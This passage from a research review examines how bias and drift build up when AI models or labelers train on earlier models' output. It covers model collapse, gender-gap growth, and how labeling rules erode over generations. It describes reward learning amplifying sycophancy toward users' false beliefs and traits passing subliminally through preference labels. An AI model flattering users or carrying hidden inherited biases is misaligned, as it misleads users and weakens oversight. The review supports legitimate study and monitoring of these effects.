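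Ren and colleagues interpret the growth as amplification of the model's own bias toward long answers, which fits their theory of maximizing learners. But the labeler may also have favored long answers, and changing its instructions altered the outcome. If so, the model was learning the labeler's preference and needn't have had any bias of its own. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The labeler also stayed the same throughout, so only the model that wrote the answers changed from round to round, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if each round's model became the labeler for the next.

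### Model collapse as language change

Most research on models trained on their own output concerns model collapse. Researchers have given the term at least eight definitions, but most of the work describes a loss of variety that begins with whatever is rare in the original data.

In a 2024 letter to *Nature*, Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths linked this problem to the way people pass on language. A language has to be easy to learn but also let speakers tell each other different things. Transmission alone favors only ease of learning, which would explain why the unfiltered languages in the laboratory chains lost words.

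Guo and colleagues tested this idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model continued 50,000 short passages, and these texts became the training data for the next model in a reinitialized chain. They ran every version five times.

Their main measure was compositionality, which they scored by comparing pairs of sentences to see whether those with similar meanings also had similar structures. For example, two sentences about one person handing something to another involve the same roles, so a systematic language would put those roles in the same order. A score near zero would mean that meaning and structure vary independently.

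They also compared three treatments of the text between generations. One kept all of it, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the best 70% as rated by a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B. That model checked whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary of it kept its meaning.

| Generation | Score with no filter | Score with the quality filter |
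|---|---|---|
| Human seed text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

These scores are for LLaMA-2, and Mistral's followed a similar course. With the random filter, LLaMA-2 ended at 0.33, so discarding text made little difference unless the choice of what to discard depended on the text itself. When Guo and colleagues replaced the judge with Flan-T5-XL, from a different model family, the final score was 0.47. The quality filter relied on a fixed judge outside the chain. If each generation had trained a new judge, the filter might have drifted along with the text.

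Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall in the unfiltered chains by the two pressures on a language, ease of learning and the need to communicate. Regular structure spreads at first because it is easy to learn. But nothing in these chains requires the text to be useful for communication, so it keeps getting simpler until the structure breaks down.

The early rise might only mean that models cleaned up inconsistencies in the human text, so the researchers also started a chain from completely regular artificial text. That chain's score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The 0.02 rise is weak evidence against the cleaning-up explanation, but the later fall clearly doesn't depend on inconsistencies in the starting text.

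### Whether the collapse is a return to the prior

Guo and colleagues take the similar final scores, 0.31 and 0.33, as a sign that the chains converged to the models' prior. They also describe convergence to the prior as amplifying its biases, but by the convergence theorem, a chain of sampling learners stops at the prior without exaggerating its biases.

In their procedure, the pretrained model wrote the first generation's text before any fine-tuning. That text is therefore a direct sample of what the model writes when given the opening words of each passage, and it scored 0.43. If the chain had been heading for the prior, its score should have stayed near 0.43, but it fell to 0.31 and was still falling in the tenth generation. The share of verbs with regular forms also moved away from the starting model's, rising from 64% in the first generation to 87% in the tenth.

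The way the models produced text could account for part of this. They ran at a temperature of 0.8, which multiplies the log odds between any two words by 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. They also used a cutoff that excludes the least likely words at each step. Suppose each model exactly reproduced the proportions in its training data. A form that writers choose 60% of the time would become slightly more common in every generation:

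log odds after t generations = 1.25^t × ln(0.6 / 0.4)

After ten generations, the form would appear 98% of the time. A rival form that started at 5% would fall to 2.5% after one generation and to 0.3% after three. No learner in this calculation has a prior, and more data wouldn't help, because the distortion occurs when the model generates text.

The experiment partly supports this. After ten generations, the compositionality score was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.31 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 1.0. But the score fell even at 1.0, which doesn't change the odds between words, so something else must also have lowered it.

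Rare forms declined the most, as both the temperature calculation and the theory of small samples would suggest. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 sentence constructions by how common they were. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared early, while plain sentences with a subject, verb and object survived. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" lasted until the tenth. A labeling policy's rare exceptions may also disappear early.

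### Biases that grow without collapse

A chain can also become more biased without losing its variety. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked the political slant of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as it trained on synthetic text. Its continuations of sentences leaned further right over time. The researchers tried three ways of preventing collapse, and the slant grew even when collapse was under control. They also found that different sets of neurons were associated with bias and collapse. In simulations, bias grew even without sampling error, which is the main cause of collapse.

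A developer who checked only the quality and variety of the text could therefore miss a growing bias. Gender bias is another example. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, and then on biographies that the models wrote themselves. They compared reinitialized and continual chains on the same task, which few studies have done.

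In one version, the model completed human biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three human examples. After each round, the researchers tested how well the model could identify a person's profession from a real biography. Their main measure was the average squared difference between its accuracy for men and for women, so a higher number means less equal treatment. They also gave the model a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%.

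| Chain | Gender gap after 5 rounds | General knowledge after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before any synthetic text | 13.2 | 42% |
| Completions, reinitialized | 17.9 | 39% |
| Completions, continual | 19.4 | 32% |
| New biographies, reinitialized | 18.9 | 37% |
| New biographies, continual | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that reinitializing partly reduces the growth in bias. That holds for the completions, but with new biographies the reinitialized chain ended with a larger gap than the continual chain. The continual chain may have improved on this measure only because it had become worse overall, since a model treats men and women more alike as it guesses more. Its knowledge score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy at naming professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

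The gap was 10.3 in the pretrained model and 13.2 after training on human biographies. It was above 13.2 after every round in all four chains, so the chains amplified the gap rather than returning it to either earlier level. This happened with and without carried-over weights. Much of the increase came in the first round, however, and the gap rose and fell by several points between rounds. The experiment can't reliably show which kind of chain amplifies more.

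Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell in all four chains, including from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continual chain with completions. Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, which the models had written, so the drop may only mean that the text was becoming more predictable.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they followed, whether the weights carried over and what selected the outputs.

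| Experiment | What it followed | Weights carried over? | What selected the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Planted traits | Mostly no | Nothing | Mostly held or faded |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Planted traits | Yes | A rule favoring the latest model | Mostly grew |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | Planted traits | No | The same rule | Mostly held |
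| Ren and colleagues | Length of answers | Yes | An AI labeler | Grew |
| Guo and colleagues | Structure of language | No | Nothing, chance or a larger model | Rose and fell, except with the larger model |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Gender gap | Both | Nothing | Grew in most chains |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the starting model already had the trait being studied (second column). Roe and colleagues planted traits that the starting model barely had, so a pull toward the prior would weaken them. The other teams tracked tendencies that the starting model already had. A pull toward the prior would leave those unchanged, so any growth must have another cause, such as a low temperature or a labeler's preferences.

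A human rule that the starting model would never have adopted, such as one against replies about doses, is like a planted trait and could fade over a labeling chain. In the same chain, a leaning the model already had, such as rejecting any reply that mentions drugs, could grow stronger.

Inheriting the previous model's weights matters most when every generation is pushed in the same direction. In the preference experiments, starting each model afresh kept the pushes from accumulating. It didn't stop the gender gap from growing or prevent the loss of irregular verbs, where the change happened in the text passed from model to model.

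The studies also differ in how small a change they could detect. Roe and colleagues would not count a trait as amplified if it gained two points per cycle for six cycles, even though it would end up 12 points higher. Guo and colleagues, with 50,000 passages per generation, could detect much smaller shifts. "Mostly idempotent" fairly describes traits that could have grown rapidly and didn't, but it does not rule out slow drift that would matter over many generations of labelers.

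## What follows for successive AI labelers

Suppose people mark 10,000 requests to a chatbot as fine to answer or not, and they approve 80% of the requests about picking locks. Without any labels, the base model, which has had only pretraining, would approve 30% of these, and its prior on the subject carries as much weight as 10 labels. A developer uses the people's labels to start a reinitialized chain of labelers, each of which labels 10,000 new requests to train the next.

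By the pooling formula for a rate, each generation keeps a share n / (n + 10) of the gap between the chain's approval rate and the base model's 30%, where n is the number of labels on lock-picking requests. The gap starts at 50 percentage points, so the expected approval rate after five generations is

30% + 50% × (n / (n + 10))⁵

| Lock-picking labels per generation | Share of the gap kept per generation | Expected approval after five generations |
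|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30% |
| 50 | 83% | 50% |
| 500 | 98% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 80% |

The danger is therefore in types of request that people rarely label, and averages over the whole batch would hide it. Suppose 200 rare types, with five labels each, make up a tenth of the batch. If approval fell from 80% to 30% for all of them, the overall approval rate would drop by only five points, even though the chain had lost the people's judgments on all 200 types.

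The strength of 10 labels is an assumption, and a stronger prior would take proportionally more labels to offset.

### Which conditions a real chain meets

The calculation assumes that a labeler with a 47% estimate approves 47% of the lock-picking requests. A developer may instead take the most likely label each time, in which case the chain does not preserve an 80% approval rate from the seed labels. If four of five seed labels are approvals, the first labeler's estimate is (4 + 3) / 15, or 47%, so it rejects every request, and so do all its successors. If 40 of 50 seed labels are approvals, the estimate is 72%, and every labeler approves every request.

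This case is extreme because it treats all lock-picking requests as interchangeable, whereas a real labeler could still tell a locksmith's question from a burglar's. Training on the labeler's probabilities, as in Constitutional AI, avoids the rounding.

A written rubric can also pass down the chain unchanged. Instructions count as part of the prior, so a rubric that specifies when to approve lock-picking requests could move every labeler's prior toward the people's 80%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a working pipeline in which AI labelers received nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set. The labelers changed between stages, from models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet to newer ones that could search the web, so they didn't all share one prior.

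The pretraining text of new base models may also contain earlier models' output. Suppose this moves each new base model's own approval rate 2% of the way toward the current labelers' rate. With 500 inherited labels per generation, the labelers' rate would fall and the base models' rate would rise until they met at about 55%. A developer who then compared the latest labeler with the latest base model would find no difference. To see the drift, the developer would need the original base model or the original human labels.

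The material to be labeled also changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges trained to pick the correct answer from a pair. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers helped, but those questions had known solutions, whereas a labeling chain has only inherited labels. If labels on old replies carry little information about new ones, the effective n is smaller than the number of labels.

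### How strongly pretraining resists contrary labels

Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested the strength of pretraining by flipping the labels in models' prompts. Each prompt had 16 examples of each class, and every positive review, for instance, was labeled "negative". They scored the models' answers on new items against the normal labels, so a low score meant that a model had adopted the flip.

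The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% with examples whose labels were flipped. The original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training to follow instructions stayed at chance or above. That training had strengthened the models' reliance on the labels' usual meanings.

The pooling formula turns these scores into a rough strength for the prior. If a model gives the usual answer 90% of the time by default and 22.5% of the time after 32 flipped examples, then

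0.9 × k / (32 + k) = 0.225

which makes k about 11 labels. A model that still gives the usual answer at least half the time has a k of 40 or more. These figures are loose, since a model may grasp the flip as a single rule instead of adjusting a rate. They also come from a harsh test. Human labeling policies seldom reverse the plain meaning of a word.

Later work found the same resistance in other models. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed that larger models override their pretraining more easily. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found that none of eight open models with 1 to 12 billion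 parameters could apply flipped labels correctly from a few examples.

Resistance to flipped labels can change with training and with the number of examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction training had weakened. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to flip sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. An equation for how beliefs change with evidence closely predicted the model's behavior (correlation 0.96).

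Most AI labelers in a chain would learn through training rather than from examples in a prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares the two methods on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models that only saw examples in the prompt did very poorly, and fine-tuned models did significantly better. This result, though from a single task, suggests that training preserves an unusual rule better than prompting does.

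### Whether a written rubric holds

The strongest current models rarely fail to apply an unfamiliar definition stated in the prompt. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 items whose prompts gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition, both GPT models used the word's usual meaning about 98% of the time.

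A rubric therefore protects a rule only if it states the rule. In another test, the models answered questions about a fictional company's vocabulary without seeing the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions wrong when the company had redefined a familiar word, and 4.2% wrong when it used the word normally. A rubric that gives "harmful" a special sense could cause the same kind of error if the labeler didn't receive the definition.

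The missing definition has to come from the source. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% of these questions correctly without definitions and 97% with the original ones. When it wrote its own definitions from general knowledge, it answered only 71% correctly, because it corrected 86 errors but made 79 new ones. In real commercial contracts, even the original definitions fixed only about half of the errors.

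Earlier results with weaker models were less encouraging. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved each definition in a set of coding instructions to a different label, so that the definition of "rally" might appear under "march". When labeling news reports of protests, the open model Mistral-7B followed the moved definition 11% of the time and kept the original label 56%.

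They then fine-tuned two models on human labels. This strengthened the original labeling by 5 to 29 percentage points on all three datasets, but didn't reliably make the models follow the written definitions more. Putting relabeled examples in the prompt worked much better, raising agreement with the new scheme on the protest reports from 0.22 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. A developer who revises a rubric but trains the next labeler on old labels may therefore get a labeler that still applies the old rule.

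Models use the label definitions they are given. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that performance dropped significantly when researchers swapped or corrupted the definitions. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, found that fuller instructions raised the average score of four small open models on coding political events from 0.46 to 0.63. But reversing the order of the entries, with the wording unchanged, altered 21% of the predictions, so two labelers with the same rubric could disagree only because its entries were ordered differently.

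Models' labels may be harder to control with instructions when a concept is fuzzy than when it has been clearly redefined. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, label toxic comments, first with only the name of the category. Adding definitions, examples or both corrected 35% of the models' errors, and 21% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence. These models are well behind the current best, and nobody has shown whether near-perfect compliance with explicit redefinitions extends to a concept as vague as toxicity.

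### The nearest evidence to a chain of labelers

No published study appears to have trained several generations of labelers, each on the previous generation's labels, starting from human preference or safety labels. J-Zero and the self-improving judge of answers about images retrain a judge on judgments from earlier rounds, but neither experiment measured whether later judges still agreed with a set of human seed labels.

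*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying repeated rounds of biased labeling. The researchers used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as a student and one as a judge. The student wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. The researchers then measured the probability the judge assigned to each continuation with and without an instruction to love, say, cats. The continuation whose probability rose most with the instruction became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected one.

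Training on these pairs made the student more likely to name cats as its favorite animal, although it had seen only numbers. Training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped had the opposite effect, so the direction of the labels caused the change. In some cases the effect grew when the researchers repeated the process with the trained student. However, the judge was the same in both rounds, so the experiment shows the effect of applying a constant bias twice and doesn't test whether a judgment passes from one labeler to the next.

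A judge's scores can pass on traits in the same way. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote invented syllables or numbers and learned by reinforcement from the scores of a judge that preferred one animal. The student's preference moved toward that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred another. But 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect was common to all of them. Comparing labelers with each other would miss any bias they share.

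Other research covers what happens when a developer replaces a judge with a newer one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals:

| Replacement | Average score | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% |

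Some of this turnover is ordinary noise, since a judge sometimes scores the same proposal differently the second time. The Mistral result is more than noise, because the new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so a developer who read only the explanations might not have noticed the repeated score.

None of these judges had trained on its predecessor's labels. Their scores changed because the model had changed. In a chain that uses a new base model in every generation, such jumps would occur in addition to any gradual drift, and their direction could vary from one generation to the next.

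### How a labeler's bias enters the reward

Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on labels can amplify a bias in those labels within a single generation. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this happens when labelers favor replies that agree with a user's false belief.

Suppose a labeler prefers the agreeing reply in 62% of comparisons between replies that are otherwise equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies then get a reward about 0.5 points higher. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model has a known ideal solution, which multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(b × reward) and rescales. The number b is larger when the penalty is weaker. If every agreeing reply has the same lead, it follows that

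new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(b × 0.5)

If a model agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training, labels that mildly favor agreement would raise that rate to 54% with b = 2 and 76% with b = 4. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% with b = 4, because training would have few agreeing replies to reinforce.

In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behavior in every setup they tried. If a model trained this way became the next labeler, and its habit of agreeing also affected its judgments, the bias could compound. Their work covers a single round of training, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

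Fresh human labels can change where a chain settles over many generations, but a hundred of them among 10,000 AI labels barely affect the next model. Xia, Xia and colleagues warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) that simply mixing human and AI labels doesn't generally remove a labeler's bias and may reinforce it.

They propose using the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI labeler approves 35% of a large batch of lock-picking requests. On a smaller set that people have also labeled, it approves 36% and the people approve 81%. The corrected rate for the large batch is

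35% − (36% − 81%) = 80%

Xia and colleagues apply this correction to the training objective instead of to a rate. They also reweight the human-labeled examples if the replies in them came from a different model. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the results were close to those from training on human labels alone. But a correction averaged over all requests could still leave the rate for lock picking wrong, so rare types of request would need their own human labels.

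### Detecting the drift

A labeler's confidence says little about whether its labels are wrong. When Casanova and colleagues gave models the wrong definition of toxicity, the models changed their labels but remained 85% to 91% confident on average. Repeating the question can also miss errors. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash the same questions ten more times and found that 41% of its errors recurred every time. A second model may not help either, because DeepSeek V4 Flash also made 78% of the errors that GPT-6 Astra made, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated.

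One useful test is to start two chains from opposite seed labels and see whether they meet. Cui and Yu varied the starting point in this way to tell a real prior from copying. For a labeling chain, the speed at which the gap closes also shows how strong the prior is. Suppose one labeler trains on 50 approvals of lock-picking requests and another on 50 rejections. With the prior from the opening example, their expected approval rates are 53/60, or 88%, and 3/60, or 5%. The gap has shrunk from 100 points to 83, so the share kept, w, is 0.83, and the strength of the prior is

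k = n × (1 − w) / w = 50 × 0.17 / 0.83, or about 10 labels

A developer could therefore use a single generation to estimate the speed of the drift before running a long chain. After five generations, the gap would shrink to 40 points.

Two chains that don't converge may still not have preserved their seed labels. If each labeler passes on only the most likely label, one chain can end at 100% approval and the other at zero. The developer therefore also has to compare each chain with its own seed labels.

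Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has an AI judge re-score a fixed set of human-labeled requests to tell whether a falling score means that a product has become worse or that the judge has changed. Because the requests and human labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its scores and the human ones.

The developer must check repeatedly for changes while avoiding false alarms. A common method runs a standard statistical test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives. In Li's experiments, this method raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each new test added another chance of a false alarm.

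Li's alternative works like a series of bets, placed before each re-scoring, that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever having 20 times the starting stake is at most 5%. A developer can therefore check the running total after every score and raise an alarm only when it reaches that level. Li's actual threshold is higher because several bets run at once. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt had distorted the main monitor, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

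Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls to the new judge and three checks in order, since an average over the fixed set isn't enough. If nearly all the scores are the same, the developer should not use the judge. If the ranking of items has changed by more than the judge's normal variation, the developer should rescore everything. If only the average has moved, the developer only needs to adjust the scale.

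The set must also contain the rare cases. If lock-picking requests make up 5 in every 10,000, a random sample of 200 would probably include none. Deliberately collecting twenty such requests would usually be enough to detect a fall in approval from 80% to 30%, but detecting a fall to 75% would take a few hundred. Li found a similar problem in monitoring products. A test that pooled all topics missed a mild decline in one topic that separate tests by topic could detect.

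### When the prior is better than the labels

Drift toward the prior can improve the labels. Human labelers get tired, misread requests and disagree with each other, and a model's pretraining draws on far more text than any of them has read. Suppose careful experts, with time to think, would approve 35% of the lock-picking requests. A chain that drifted from the original labelers' 80% to 30% would then have corrected most of their error.

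Some evidence supports this possibility. In the toxicity experiments, models given the wrong definition still averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 82% for models given the right one. Models did slightly better with one wrong definition, taken from a dataset of hateful comments on Fox News stories, than with the right one. Casanova and colleagues suggest that a model's prior may limit how badly it performs when the instructions are poor. They also note that the human labels may fit some other definition better than the official one.

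*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests machine-made labels more directly. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, relabeled a public dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. The researchers trained one model on the probe's labels and another on the dataset's 50,000 original labels. When they trained the models with identity preference optimization, human judges preferred the first model's answers in 76.2% of 250 comparisons. When they used direct preference optimization instead, the model trained on the original labels did better. The experiment covered only one step of relabeling.

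Even a helpful drift can go too far. Suppose the experts would approve 60%, and each generation inherits 50 labels on lock picking:

| Generation | Expected approval | Distance from the experts' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Seed labels | 80% | 20 points |
| 1 | 72% | 12 points |
| 2 | 65% | 5 points |
| 3 | 59% | 1 point |
| 4 | 54% | 6 points |
| 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The labels improve for three generations and then get worse, but the chain itself contains no sign of when the decline begins. To find that point, the developer would have to show experts the requests on which early and late labelers disagree, without revealing which labeler gave which answer.

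The argument for the prior also assumes that there is a correct answer. Pretraining may well help a model judge whether a comment contains a threat, which is largely a question of fact. But whether a company's chatbot should discuss lock picking is partly the company's decision. If the company has chosen a more permissive rule than most of the internet would suggest, a return to the prior undoes that choice, even if the prior is sensible.
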